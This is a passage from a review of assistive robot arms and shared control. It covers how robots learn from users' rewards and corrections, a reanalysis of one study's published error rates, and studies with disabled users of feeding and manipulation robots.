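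Such training can depend heavily on the user, as tests with simulated players show. One player pressed the right keys but reacted slowly. Another fired only the side thrusters to show which way to go and left the rest to the software, somewhat like a person who can manage only a single left-right switch. When this second player was flying, software trained with the same kind of player landed successfully in 46 percent of attempts, while software trained with the slow player never did. Software trained with able-bodied players might likewise fail someone who steers differently.

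When Reddy and colleagues gave the software the possible landing sites and a roughly correct model of the slow player, Bayesian goal inference worked better than learning from raw commands. They recommend goal inference where possible. Their network considers only the current command, so several pushes to the left have no more effect than one.

### Later systems

Many later systems are designed to need less practice with a real person. One approach is residual policy learning, in which the software learns to add a correction to the user's command instead of choosing the whole action. Charles Schaff and Matthew Walter applied it to shared control in 2020. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) extends it from simulation to delicate manipulation with a real robot, and identifies the choice of simulated user for training as a central difficulty,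 the same problem that Reddy and colleagues' simulated players revealed.

*Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that first learned to assist from simulated arm movements and then refined its help as people used it.

Recent systems have also returned to inferring the user's goal. ARAS, described in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), keeps a Bayesian belief about the goal, based on recent commands and an overhead camera. A policy network trained by reinforcement learning then picks the arm's next action, so the user can steer a seven-joint arm with a few simple commands and no mode changes. Success rose from 86 percent under direct teleoperation to 92.8 percent, and people finished faster with fewer key presses. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) trains the belief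 and the policy together.

Some recent systems need no rewards from the user. *To the Noise and Back* (2023) applied diffusion models, best known for generating images, to shared control. Song and colleagues used a ready-made vision-language-action model, and their users still had to steer or speak for 56.5 percent of the task. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 12 people used a joystick to share control with a robot arm that built up a library of skills as they repeated tasks. When the library was empty, the user had to steer through the whole first attempt, which may be harder for someone with a motor impairment than pressing a reward button many times.

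### Prostheses, brain signals and therapy robots

The wearer of a powered prosthesis is well placed to reward it because they know what movement they intended and can see what the limb did. In a 2011 experiment by Patrick Pilarski and colleagues, a person's rewards trained the controller of a prosthetic arm to turn electrical signals from muscles into movement. MacGlashan and colleagues count this as a success for treating feedback as reward, though they suspect that their COACH algorithm might do better.

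The wearer would need a separate way to give the reward, since they already use their muscles to control the arm. Some assistance avoids this problem. *Affective Shared Autonomy* describes a prosthetic wrist that uses a camera to rotate to the right angle as the hand approaches an object, while the wearer decides when to move to the next phase and completes the grasp.

For people who can't easily press anything, a brain signal could serve as the reward, so they would only have to watch the robot. When someone notices a mistake, their brain activity changes in a characteristic way that electrodes on the scalp can detect. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) surveys ways to use brain activity as feedback for a learning machine.

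Such signals are noisy, but the robot could still learn from repetition. If the software reads the user's reaction correctly 80 percent of the time, the majority of three independent readings is right about 90 percent of the time. More fundamentally, the brain reacts only to mistakes the user notices, so the software may treat an unnoticed mistake as approved. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* combines facial expressions with TAMER, but expressions have the same limit, and some conditions that impair movement also affect the face.

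An interface could also learn without judgement from the user. *First Contact*, by Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, describes a method that adjusts the interface to strengthen the statistical link between the user's commands and what happens next. This might suit eye-gaze controls, since a user who steers with their eyes cannot also use them freely to approve or disapprove. But a strong link does not guarantee that the robot moves as the user wants.

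The person who teaches a therapy robot is often not the person it helps. *User Interactions and Negative Examples to Improve the Learning of Semantic Rules*, by Suárez-Hernández, Andriella and colleagues, presents a system that lets therapists teach a robot new board exercises for people with cognitive impairments. The therapist demonstrates legal moves instead of giving rewards, and the robot works out the rules. In one exercise, odd-numbered pieces move sideways to the last column and even-numbered pieces move up to the top row.

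If the robot sees only correct demonstrations, it may conclude that any piece can move to any free square. A single example of a forbidden move is enough for it to separate the two rules again. Therapists might not think to show forbidden moves, so the robot asks whether a particular move is allowed. The question also shows the therapist some of what the robot has misunderstood, much as Sophie's gaze did for its players. Suárez-Hernández and colleagues measured the benefit of different questioning strategies in simulation and tried the system with human teachers and a real robot only as an illustration. The therapist can see the board and knows the rules, but the patient, who knows best whether an exercise is too hard or too dull, has no part in this teaching.

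## Correcting the robot, and when people fail to

A reward shows the robot only whether it did well, while a correction also shows what it should have done instead. When the user pulls the gripper away from the cup and towards the tissue, the robot gets both a sign that it was wrong and an example of a better movement. Some robots learn from corrections. In ordinary shared control, however, a correction changes the motion only for the moment, according to *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), so the user may have to repeat it the next day.

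### Replacing an action before it happens

In SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), the robot shows what it is about to do and gives its teacher a moment to choose something else. Senft, Baxter and colleagues tested this in a rebuilt version of Sophie's Kitchen, the cake-baking game that Thomaz used to study rewards (*Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, 2017).

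Sophie looks at the object or place involved in its next action, then waits two seconds. If the player does nothing, Sophie carries out the action and the software records a reward of 0.25. If the player clicks on something else, Sophie switches to an action involving that instead, which earns 0.5, and the rejected action earns nothing. Players never have to give rewards themselves, because every action that goes ahead counts as approved.

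Forty people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, taught Sophie with both SPARC and interactive reinforcement learning. In interactive reinforcement learning, they gave rewards and could direct Sophie's attention to an object. Half of the participants used SPARC first, and the other half used it second. They had three sessions with each method, each starting with an untrained Sophie and lasting at most 25 minutes. After each session, Sophie tried to bake the cake alone.

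Sophie baked the cake after 79 of the 120 SPARC sessions. With interactive reinforcement learning, only five of the 40 people taught Sophie the whole recipe. SPARC also took less time, with a median of 9.0 minutes in the first session compared with 16.3, and led to fewer failed attempts and a lower workload. Thirty-eight people preferred SPARC, and half the participants gave reasons to do with control, though ten people found interactive reinforcement learning more natural.

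A better reward learner would probably have narrowed the gap. Most of Thomaz's players had succeeded with rewards, and Senft and colleagues suggest that those players knew more about machine learning. But Senft's team had also removed the part of Q-learning that passes rewards back to earlier actions. That change disadvantages teachers who reward only some of the right actions, while SPARC rewards every action automatically. SPARC players could also command any action, whereas players using rewards could direct Sophie's attention only to objects in front of the robot.

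On an assistive arm, the two-second preview before each action would add 56 seconds of waiting to a 28-action recipe, even if the robot got everything right. Two seconds may also be too short for a sip-and-puff user who has to wait for the right option to scroll past. The method suits tasks with separate steps, such as choosing the next bite of food, better than continuous steering.

The robot also learns something false when the user is briefly inattentive. If the user looks away when the robot proposes the cup, the robot fetches the cup and counts it as approved. Suppose the robot's estimates start at 0, and it uses Thomaz's learning rate of 0.3 but ignores later rewards. If the user misses three proposals of the cup, the estimate for the cup rises to 0.16. One correction then raises the estimate for the tissue to only 0.15, so the robot will propose the cup again.

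*From Evaluating to Teaching* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues) describes a study in which a teacher used SPARC to train a robot tutor over 25 sessions with children. The teacher reported making a few errors. She could delete the mistaken examples from the robot's data with a button, but she could not repair what the robot had already done in front of the child. The user of an assistive arm would likewise need one command to delete a mistaken example and another to reverse the arm's action, for instance by putting a cup back.

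In a related proposal, *Toward Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Partial States for Social HRI* by Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, the robot also shows the reasons for its suggestion. In a game about which animals eat which, a robot that wanted to move the eagle to the rat would highlight both animals, because it had considered their energy and the distance between them. The supervisor could then correct the reasons as well as the action. However, doing nothing would count as +1 and cancelling as −1, so a lapse of attention would carry as much weight as a deliberate refusal.

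### Pushing the arm off its path

A person next to a robot arm can also correct it by hand. Many arms that are safe to push behave like a spring, giving way under the push and returning to their planned path when the person lets go. So if the arm is carrying a mug too high above the table, the person has to hold it down for the whole movement.

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat the push as information about what the person wants. Their robot scores a path by its features, such as how close it stays to the table, and gives each feature a weight. When someone pushes the arm, the software bends the planned path in the direction of the push, somewhat like an elastic band with fixed ends. It takes the bent path as the one the person wants and updates the weights:

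new θ = θ + η × ( Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path) )

Here Φ is the list of feature values for a path, θ is the list of weights, and η is the learning rate. Bajcsy and colleagues write the learning rate as α, which is unrelated to the blending weight. The robot then plans a new path with the new weights and follows it for the rest of the task.

Suppose the only feature that can change is closeness to the table, which runs from 0 at a height of 50 centimetres to 1 at the tabletop. The robot gives it a weight of 0 and plans to carry the mug at 40 centimetres, where closeness is 0.2. A person pushes the arm down, and the bent path runs at 30 centimetres, where closeness is 0.4. With η at 2, the new weight is:

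0 + 2 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.4

Suppose also that each 0.1 of weight lowers the planned path by 2.5 centimetres. The robot now carries the mug at 30 centimetres, and the person can let go. If η were 1, the mug would settle at 35 centimetres and need another push, while an η of 4 would lower it to 20 centimetres and the person would have to push it back up.

Ten people with technical backgrounds corrected a Kinova arm by hand when it tilted a cup, carried the cup too high or moved it over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time correcting an arm that learned from their corrections than one that sprang back, and the learning arm's path came closer to the right one (p < 0.0001 for each). They rated the learning arm's understanding at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other arm.

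Participants did not find the robot more predictable, though. One said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode". The task was also easier than it would be at home, because the researchers had shown participants the correct path beforehand and the robot had only one task-related weight to learn.

Many people who need an assistive arm could not push it like this. The same update could work with a joystick, since the software only needs a command that changes the planned path. But a person who can control only one axis at a time would have to correct the height and tilt of a cup separately.

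### When one push changes two things

People who push a robot arm down towards the table often tilt the cup it is holding as well. If the robot learns from everything that changed, it infers that they care less about keeping the cup upright, and they then have to correct that too.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, tried to limit the effect of accidental changes by having the robot update only the weight of the feature that a push changed most. If a push raises closeness to the table by 0.2 and lowers uprightness by 0.1, the robot changes only the weight for closeness. This method fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the same push lowered uprightness by 0.3, the robot would change only the weight for uprightness, and so learn only from the mistake.

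Twelve people compared the two rules. When both the height and the tilt of the cup were wrong, updating one feature at a time brought the robot's final weights closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, this rule protected the correct weight for tilt but learned the height significantly less well. In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction under this rule, and people felt less need to undo what it had learned. The rule did not significantly reduce how much force people used or how long they spent on corrections.

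### What these robots assume about people

Robots learn well from corrections only if their software is based on correct assumptions about when and how people correct them. The paper *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* identifies three common assumptions: people step in only when the robot makes a real error, they recognize errors accurately, and they weigh the precision of a correction against the effort it takes.

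SPARC depends on people recognizing errors, because it rewards every action they don't correct. Bajcsy and colleagues' method assumes that the path after a person's push is better than the planned one. It also subtracts a penalty for force from the person's reward, so a person who dislikes effort should stop pushing once the path is good enough.

To test the assumptions, the researchers had 60 people from a university community each supervise a Kinova arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the hole of the same colour. Participants could take hold of the arm and guide it at any time. The researchers told them that the robot was learning and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact, the robot followed a script, and everyone received the full payment.

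A good robot was on course to succeed in 48 of the 64 attempts and a poor one in 16. Half of the planned failures ended in a hole of the wrong colour and half missed the holes altogether. The arm's motion was predictable, legible or deliberately misleading, which made six groups of ten people. The paper gives these average rates:

| Measure | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
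| Planned successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Uncorrected attempts that were planned failures | 4.1% | 7.1% |

The researchers concluded that people missed fewer of the good robot's errors than the poor one's. They had expected people to trust the good robot and miss more. They think people hold a good robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

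### An error in the published rates

The first and third rows of the table can't both be right. The poor robot was going to fail in 48 attempts per person. If people missed 11.3 percent of these failures, they left about 5.4 uncorrected, along with about 15.7 successes. Failures would then make up 26 percent of the uncorrected attempts, not 4.1 percent. For the good robot, the same calculation gives 1 percent, not 7.1 percent.

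The paper has probably swapped the two rows. If people missed 4.1 percent of the poor robot's failures and 7.1 percent of the good robot's, failures would make up about 11 and 2.5 percent of the uncorrected attempts, close to the 11.3 and 2.8 percent in the first row. The total number of corrections also suggests a swap. The published rates imply about 1,895 corrections, but the researchers collected more than 1,950. With the rows swapped, the total would be about 1,980.

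If so, the researchers' original prediction was right, and people missed more errors when the robot was usually good. This would fit the safari experiment, in which people checked the cat feeder less often the longer it worked. It would also reverse the paper's advice to be more cautious about treating silence as approval when the robot is good, because an uncorrected attempt would have been a failure about one time in nine with the poor robot and one time in 36 with the good one.

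The swap does not affect the finding on needless corrections. Across all participants combined, nearly a quarter of the corrections of the good robot were unnecessary, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for the poor one. The difference is partly because the good robot made three times as many successful movements that someone could interrupt by mistake. The rate also varied widely between people, so a few of them may have made most of the needless corrections.

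People also stepped in earlier with the good robot. When the motion was predictable or legible, they let the poor robot cover about 95 percent of its path before correcting it, and the good one about 85 percent. Needless corrections may explain some of this gap, since they probably come early, before people can see that the shape is going into the right hole. The analysis also treated every correction as independent, although each person made many, so it probably overstates how certain the difference is.

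People corrected the poorly performing robot so late that a learner like Spencer and colleagues' model car would have counted most of the movement towards the wrong place as good enough.

The results only weakly supported the assumption about effort. Corrections that took more force over a longer time tended to end nearer the right position and angle, but the correlation was weak in every group, and weaker for the poor robot with legible motion than for the one with predictable motion. A hard push is therefore slight evidence that the person placed the arm carefully.

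### Why legible motion made no difference

Legible motion had no significant effect on how accurately people corrected the robot. Each kind of motion had only 20 participants, ten per robot, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. People also made few errors of either kind, which left little room for improvement.

The task itself may be a better explanation. Participants only had to decide whether the robot was about to fail, and they could wait until the shape was almost at a hole. By then, it was clear where the shape was going, even on a misleading path. If people had relied on the early part of the movement, the misleading motion should have caused more mistakes, but it did not increase them significantly.

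A user who shares control with the robot has to steer from the start. In Liu and colleagues' tests, people could tell early on from legible motion that the robot had understood them, and they pushed the joystick less. Measuring the accuracy of a last-moment correction would not capture this benefit. Correcting late also takes less effort for someone who can grab the arm and move it by hand than for someone who has to bring it back with a joystick and several mode changes. The study admitted only people who could stand for up to an hour.

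### Telling people what to correct

People might correct a robot better if they knew what it had failed to learn. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for gaps in what a robot has learned from demonstrations. Suppose a person keeps a mug upright in all ten demonstrations, but its distance from a laptop varies from 10 to 40 centimetres. Either the person doesn't care how close the mug is to the laptop, or they were concentrating on keeping it upright. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations, so it tells the person that it is unsure about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

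To test whether naming the feature helps, Merker and colleagues had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug across a table. All of them knew the four goals: keep the mug upright, stay low, and avoid both electronics and people. The robot asked for three demonstrations in one of three ways. It only asked, first replayed how it would do the task, or explained what it was unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop.

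After an explanation, the path the robot chose improved by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. It got worse by 0.018 after a bare request and by 0.016 after a replay. The result after an explanation differed significantly from the other two (p < 0.001), but the improvement was small.

Most of the benefit came from how the software used the demonstrations. It treated those given after an explanation mainly as evidence about the named feature, on the assumption that people had concentrated on it. Without this weighting, these demonstrations also made the robot worse, by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three kinds of request, the results no longer differed significantly. But the weighting would be unjustified on a real robot after a bare request, because the robot would have no information about what the person had been thinking about.

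The explanation changed what people attended to. After the explanation, nearly all reported emphasizing the feature it named, whereas after a replay they often picked the wrong one. They were also less consistent about the other features after the explanation, which is another reason for the software to give those features less weight.

Even so, people interpreted the explanation in opposite ways. Some took "distance to the laptop" as a request to keep well away from it, while others showed the robot how close it could safely come. The question "Should I stay further from the laptop?" would have been clearer, and a user could answer it with one switch.

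The explanation did not significantly reduce workload, because people still had to move the same arm along much the same path. Five people preferred the explanation, five the replay and two the bare request. One person who liked the replay found it easier to make a small change to an existing path than to start over. The robot's explanation was always correct, because the researchers had chosen the gap. A robot that named the wrong feature would draw people's attention away from the real problem.

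Users can also explain their corrections to the machine. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *Interactive Explanations*, built a program that plays a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* and answers questions such as why it didn't jump to the right. The user can then fill in a sentence that gives a better action, a goal and when they apply. The program practises for 5 to 30 seconds and changes its behaviour in every situation that fits the description. Thirteen people with no expertise in reinforcement learning were able to find and repair faults this way.

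Knowing why a user corrected an assistive arm would help the robot determine how broadly to apply the correction. A user who steers the gripper away from a cup may want a tissue instead, or may want the cup but be worried about a full glass in front of it. In the second case, the robot should learn to go around full glasses. But filling in a sentence to explain the correction takes many selections with a switch, so the robot might do better to offer two likely reasons and let the user pick one.

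### What a correction and its absence reveal

The end of a correction is usually its most informative part. Even a needless correction in the shape-sorting task generally showed the robot where the shape belonged, so learning from it did little harm. The movement before the correction is less informative, because people may have stepped in long after the error began. Side effects of the correction, such as a tilted cup, may mean nothing.

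A user who says nothing or lets go of the joystick may agree with what the robot is doing, or may be exhausted. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a robot arm heads for the wrong object in a quarter of its reaches. A rested user fails to interrupt 7 percent of the wrong reaches and interrupts 10 percent of the right ones, while a tired user fails to interrupt 40 percent of the wrong reaches and interrupts 2 percent of the right ones.

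| What the robot observes | Rested user | Tired user |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a corrected reach was wrong | 76% | 91% |
| Chance that an uncorrected reach was wrong | 2.5% | 12% |

When the user is tired, the robot should therefore give more weight to a correction and less to silence. SPARC can't make this adjustment because its rewards are fixed at 0.25 and 0.5. A robot could estimate how often uncorrected reaches are wrong by occasionally asking the user, after one of them, whether it had brought the right thing. Over 50 such questions, the rested user would answer "no" about once and the tired user about six times.

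## What users with disabilities prefer and what daily use demands

The people who need an assistive arm differ from the people who usually test one in how tired they get. They may also value the robot's help differently, because their alternative is often another person's help or no meal. A few small studies have asked disabled users how much they want the robot to do.

### Steering by hand or leaving it to the robot

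Kim, Hazlett and colleagues (2010), in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, had ten people with spinal cord injuries use a robot arm in weekly sessions for three weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of two groups. One group controlled the gripper's position and angle. The other clicked on an object in the gripper camera's picture, and the arm went and grasped it. Both groups fetched six household objects from two shelves, one at worktop height and one near the floor. The clicking group worked faster and gave fewer commands.

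Participants then rated the arm's effect on their lives from −3 to 3. Ratings averaged 2.19 in the steering group and 2.00 in the clicking group. Collier and colleagues cite the journal version of the study, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (2012), as a case where less effort did not bring more satisfaction.

The study by Kim and colleagues is weak evidence that disabled users prefer to steer. They report no significance test for the difference between the steering and clicking groups. If each group had five members, the published averages and spreads give a p-value of about 0.57. The clicking group also scored higher on the self-esteem part of the questionnaire (1.90 against 1.70), and no participant tried both methods.

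In the clicking group, people who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (r = −0.90). Performance and satisfaction were only weakly linked in the steering group (r = −0.30). Kim and colleagues conclude that people tolerate their own poor performance more readily than the machine's. In interviews, participants thought they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but liked being in charge.

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) tested smaller differences in autonomy. Ten people with mobility impairments ate fruit from a fork held by a Jaco arm. In the version with the least autonomy, the user chose how the fork pierced the fruit, when it approached and at what angle it reached the mouth. In three other versions, the robot made one of these decisions. Ratings of control, effort and willingness to use the robot daily did not differ significantly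 between the versions. The result was the same for eight other disabled people who watched videos of an actor using the robot.

Even the least autonomous version moved the arm by itself, so the study did not test whether people would rather steer it themselves. One participant, who had access to a Kinova arm without autonomy, estimated that using it to bring a piece of fruit to his mouth would take 45 minutes, whereas a trial in the study took a minute and a half.

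Participants said they would accept the robot failing to pick up food about 30 percent of the time and failing to deliver it to the mouth about 25 percent of the time. Nobody noticed a deliberate five-second delay before the robot approached.

The six participants with the most severe impairments rated the robot significantly higher on the autonomy questions than the other four did (p < 0.03). One of the six said using it "totally beats going hungry". If this pattern holds more widely, tests with able-bodied people will underestimate how much help the most disabled users want.

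Asking which decisions users want to control, and how, may also be more useful than asking how much autonomy they want the robot to have. One participant wanted to give a single command and let the robot decide everything else except the speed. Most participants preferred to control the robot by voice when eating alone and through a web page when eating in company.

One solution is to let people set the assistance themselves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) asked 17 people to do this, four of them with spinal cord injuries, and everyone found a setting they were happy to keep. According to Collier and colleagues, these settings did not give the best performance, even though people had also tried the ones that did.

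### Help and the sense of agency

Collier and colleagues tested whether people feel less in control when the robot does more. Twenty-four people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to a can, with the robot's share of control, α, set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They then rated four statements, including one that the arm had moved as if it were obeying their will. Ratings on all four fell as α rose. The robot always knew which object was the goal, so wrong guesses did not cause the drop.

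Users had a weaker sense of agency on reaches with shorter paths (the correlation between path length and sense of agency was 0.52). A higher α both shortens the path and takes control away from the user, so this correlation does not show that short paths themselves reduce agency.

Collier and colleagues suggest that people compare the arm's movement with the one they commanded, and feel less in control the larger the angle between the two. If so, legible motion could weaken the sense of agency. In the earlier example, the user pushed directly towards the tissue, about 5 degrees left of straight ahead, while the robot exaggerated by aiming 30 degrees left. The gripper moved about 15 degrees left with α at 0.4, which was 10 degrees away from the user's push, and about 25 degrees left with α at 0.8, which was 20 degrees away. If the robot had also aimed directly at the tissue, there would have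 been no difference. This mismatch may be why some of Liu and colleagues' participants found the most legible setting too assertive.

In the second part of the study, participants could set α themselves with a dial. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 54 percent of trials, but the dial started at 0.5, and in two thirds of trials participants didn't turn it during the reach. They chose an α of about 1 in 20 percent of trials and 0 in only 5 percent, so many of those who moved away from the default wanted more help, regardless of how it affected their sense of agency. Collier and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to disabled people, who may experience agency differently.

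Although automation can reduce agency, Collier and colleagues cite four studies in which it increased agency, including one by Endo and colleagues on external forces in physical interaction with a machine. In another, by Inoue and colleagues, people credited themselves with an improvement in performance even when they knew they had been helped. People may experience help as their own doing when it completes the movement they intended, but as interference when it changes the movement's direction.

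Who decides what the robot will do also matters. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate robots with four levels of autonomy for household tasks. People's sense of agency depended on whether the robot acted autonomously and on whether a third party programmed or operated it. They largely kept that sense when they had programmed the robot themselves, even though it acted on its own. For risky jobs, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, people more strongly preferred robots that left them in control.

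In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference in reliability between shared control and full automation. Fifteen pairs of people used two robots to serve themselves food and drink in a simulated kitchen. They succeeded in 12 of 15 runs with shared control, 10 with full automation and 2 when they also had to steer the robots around the room.

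The two conditions also used different controls. People picked objects by looking at them under shared control, but by imagining a movement to the left or right under full automation. In tests, the software read these imagined movements correctly only 59 percent of the time. Each pair had to make four choices this way, and at that rate all four would be right in 12 percent of runs. The pairs did far better, partly because the software waited for three matching readings and partly because they could cancel a wrong choice by clenching their jaw.

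The participants, all healthy adults, generally preferred full automation, which took 151 seconds on average, compared with 425 for shared control. Their sense of agency tended to be higher with shared control, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065).

### Who took part

People with motor impairments are largely missing from the tests of legible motion and displays. Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris tested their wheelchair with able-bodied drivers. Belsare and colleagues recruited at universities, as did Jonnavittula and Losey. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Hoegerman and colleagues report any participants with a motor impairment.

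Disabled people have taken part mainly in tests of steering and feeding. Nejati Javaremi and Argall included eight people with spinal cord injuries, and all 24 participants in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* had limited use of their arms. These studies help show which controls people can operate, but they don't show whether someone who can barely turn their head would notice a gripper swinging to the left.

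### Ten meals at home

The most detailed accounts of what disabled users correct outside the laboratory come from feeding robots. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* describes one that Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues (2025) designed with two men with quadriplegia. One of the men, who died before he could try it at home, had looked forward to a robot because "it would be me feeding me". The user taps a piece of food in a camera picture, so the robot does not have to infer which one they want. The user can also pause the arm at any time, send it back or steer it.

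Six disabled people first used the robot in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. It picked up food in 137 of 182 attempts. A typical bite took between 1 minute and 2 minutes 26 seconds, depending on the person, whereas people without disabilities take 18 to 30 seconds. The two slowest users controlled the robot by voice or with a mouth joystick, neither of which they could use while chewing, though one of these users also had a slower version of the robot.

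Users solved 47 problems themselves through the app, and the researchers stepped in 24 times, for instance to move the plate or restart the software. But 22 of the 47 came from one man whose phone kept covering the app with pop-ups. The other five users solved 25 problems themselves, and the researchers stepped in 21 times for them.

The second of the two men then ate ten meals with the robot at home over five days. The table shows the main things he corrected.

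| Problem | What he did |
|---|---|
| The arm came too close to his computer | Changed its resting position and tried the movement again |
| Reflections on his forehead confused the face detector | Had a carer put a cap on his head |
| Poor light made the face detector unreliable | Steered the fork to his mouth himself |
| Steering to his mouth took too many commands | Moved the resting position so that turning a single joint was enough |
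| The robot found no acceptable path to the food | Steered the arm to a better starting point and let the robot continue |
| The fork came down beside the food | Paused the robot above the plate and steered the rest |

All of these corrections were to where the arm moved and how it did the job, not to a wrong guess of his goal. Unlike a push on a joystick, a change to a saved position also helped at later meals. In six of the ten meals, the robot brought at least 80 percent of the bites to his mouth without his steering.

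The fork still approached at eye level, whatever he changed. He could eat while watching television but not while working, because he had to monitor the robot. But he found it empowering to eat slowly in his own way instead of being frustrated by how someone else fed him. He was a co-author of the paper, so he was hardly a typical user, and the researchers were present throughout.

### Asking before the costly step

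Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *FEAST*, interviewed 21 people who need help with eating and collected 46 kinds of request, many of which conflicted. One person wanted the robot to choose the bites during social meals, while another said that pressing a switch and then waiting made him feel he was no longer in control. The *FEAST* robot can meet 36 of the 46 kinds of request, compared with 17 for Nanavati and colleagues' system.

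Two disabled co-authors each ate three meals with the robot at home, and the researchers rarely intervened. One of them can hardly move their head, so the robot has to place food inside their mouth. The robot normally waits for an open mouth before it approaches, but talking would set it off by accident. The user therefore recorded their own gesture for meals in company, which was to hold the mouth open for longer.

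What the robot does when the user doesn't respond depends on what could go wrong. If the user does not respond within ten seconds, the robot picks up the piece of food it has chosen, since a mistake at this step wastes a bite. Bringing the food to the mouth could hurt someone if it goes wrong, so the robot first asks the user to confirm and then waits for the mouth to open. The user can set the waiting time anywhere from 5 to 100 seconds, which matters for a person who needs more than ten seconds to reach a button.

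A light on the arm also shows when the robot needs attention. Jenamani and colleagues added it for people who watch television while they eat. It might have helped the man who could not work during meals, although he would still have had to stop reading each time it lit up.

### Twelve days with muscle signals

Other robots work away from the table. *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) describes a four-legged robot with an arm. A user steered the robot at home with a mouth joystick, and giving it more autonomy reduced the user's mental effort.

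For *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), Yang, Hodgson and colleagues spent twelve days in the home of a 39-year-old man who had been paralysed for 19 years. He wore sleeves with 128 electrodes on each forearm. When he tried to move his hands, the electrodes picked up faint muscle signals, which software turned into commands for a mobile robot. He used the robot for 11 tasks, including drinking, opening doors and holding up a tablet to photograph an aquarium.

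A screen showed the user which gesture the software had recognized, and he could practise in a neutral mode that kept the robot still. He could therefore tell a misread gesture from a badly chosen command, which is difficult when the arm's motion is the only clue. Unintended movements during active control were rare and usually small enough for him to correct easily.

The researchers also typically retrained the software twice a day, because the sleeves slipped and the contact with the skin changed. A home system would have to let the user or a carer do this.

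### The view from a chair or a bed

The man in Nanavati and colleagues' home study spent alternate days in bed because he could not sit up two days in a row. On those days, the arm stood on a hospital table instead of his wheelchair, so he saw it from another angle. A robot that plans legible motion for the user's viewpoint would have to recalculate that motion whenever the arm switched between wheelchair and table.

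A low viewpoint also makes some movements harder to read. If the user's eyes are 30 centimetres above the table and 90 centimetres from the nearest object, two objects 10 centimetres apart appear almost 6 degrees apart when they are side by side, but less than 2 degrees apart when one is behind the other. From there, the arm's sideways swing would still be a useful signal, but how far it reaches would not. A box on a phone or tablet works from either position if the arm doesn't block the screen.

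When the robot is in another room, the user needs its camera images, as Yang and Hodgson's participant did. If the box were drawn on those images, the user wouldn't have to look at a second screen.

The stop control must move with the user. Nanavati and colleagues repositioned the emergency button before each meal because someone in bed cannot reach a button on the wheelchair. Voice commands work in any posture. *Assistive Robotic Manipulation Performance Evaluation between Manual and Semi-Autonomous Control* gives this as a reason for using them, but the five people who tested its system were all able-bodied.

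### Low vision, hearing loss and loss of touch

A user who can't see the arm well gets little from legible motion or a box on a screen. The robot can name the inferred goal aloud, and the user can stop the arm with a large button found by touch. Undoing the last action is harder, because the user first has to know what went wrong. The robot could say what it has just picked up before offering to put it back.

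Arulkumaran, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of visual and auditory EEG interfaces*, had people choose a robot's next task by attending to options that the system either displayed or spoke aloud. People differed in which version they used better and which they preferred, so neither should be the only one available.

A deaf user can rely on the arm's motion, a screen or a light. A vibrating wristband may not work as a substitute for sound if the user has a spinal cord injury, which often takes away feeling as well as movement. The man in the twelve-day study has no feeling or movement below his injury and would probably feel nothing at the wrist. The device would have to touch skin above the level of the injury, perhaps on the neck or shoulder.

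### Slow and involuntary movement

People who move slowly need signals that stay visible until they respond, such as a box on a screen rather than a spoken name. They also need long or adjustable waiting times, especially when the robot treats silence as agreement.

For people with spasms, starting the robot should be harder than stopping it, because an accidental start can send a fork towards someone's face, while an accidental stop only delays the task by a few seconds. Yang and Hodgson's system moved the robot only when at least 6 of the last 11 readings showed the same gesture, which took between 0.24 and 0.44 seconds. This blocks a brief misreading but not a spasm that lasts half a second and resembles a command. The same delay would be a drawback in a stop control, since an arm moving at the Jaco's top speed travels almost 9 centimetres in 0.44 seconds.

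The stop control should use a part of the body that the person controls well. Douglas and colleagues' software recognized a clenched jaw 96 percent of the time in tests, so clenching is a good way to cancel when the robot is fetching objects. Clenching and voice commands are poor cancel signals during meals because the person is using their mouth to eat. A button beside the head or hand is safer then, and a single press to move the fork back would be easier than steering it away.

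### Fatigue

Several of the people Jenamani and colleagues interviewed said how they wanted to control the robot would change with their energy during the day. The same person may be happy to steer at breakfast but want the robot to take over by dinner. A setting the user can change with one command suits these changes better than an α that a researcher chose in advance.

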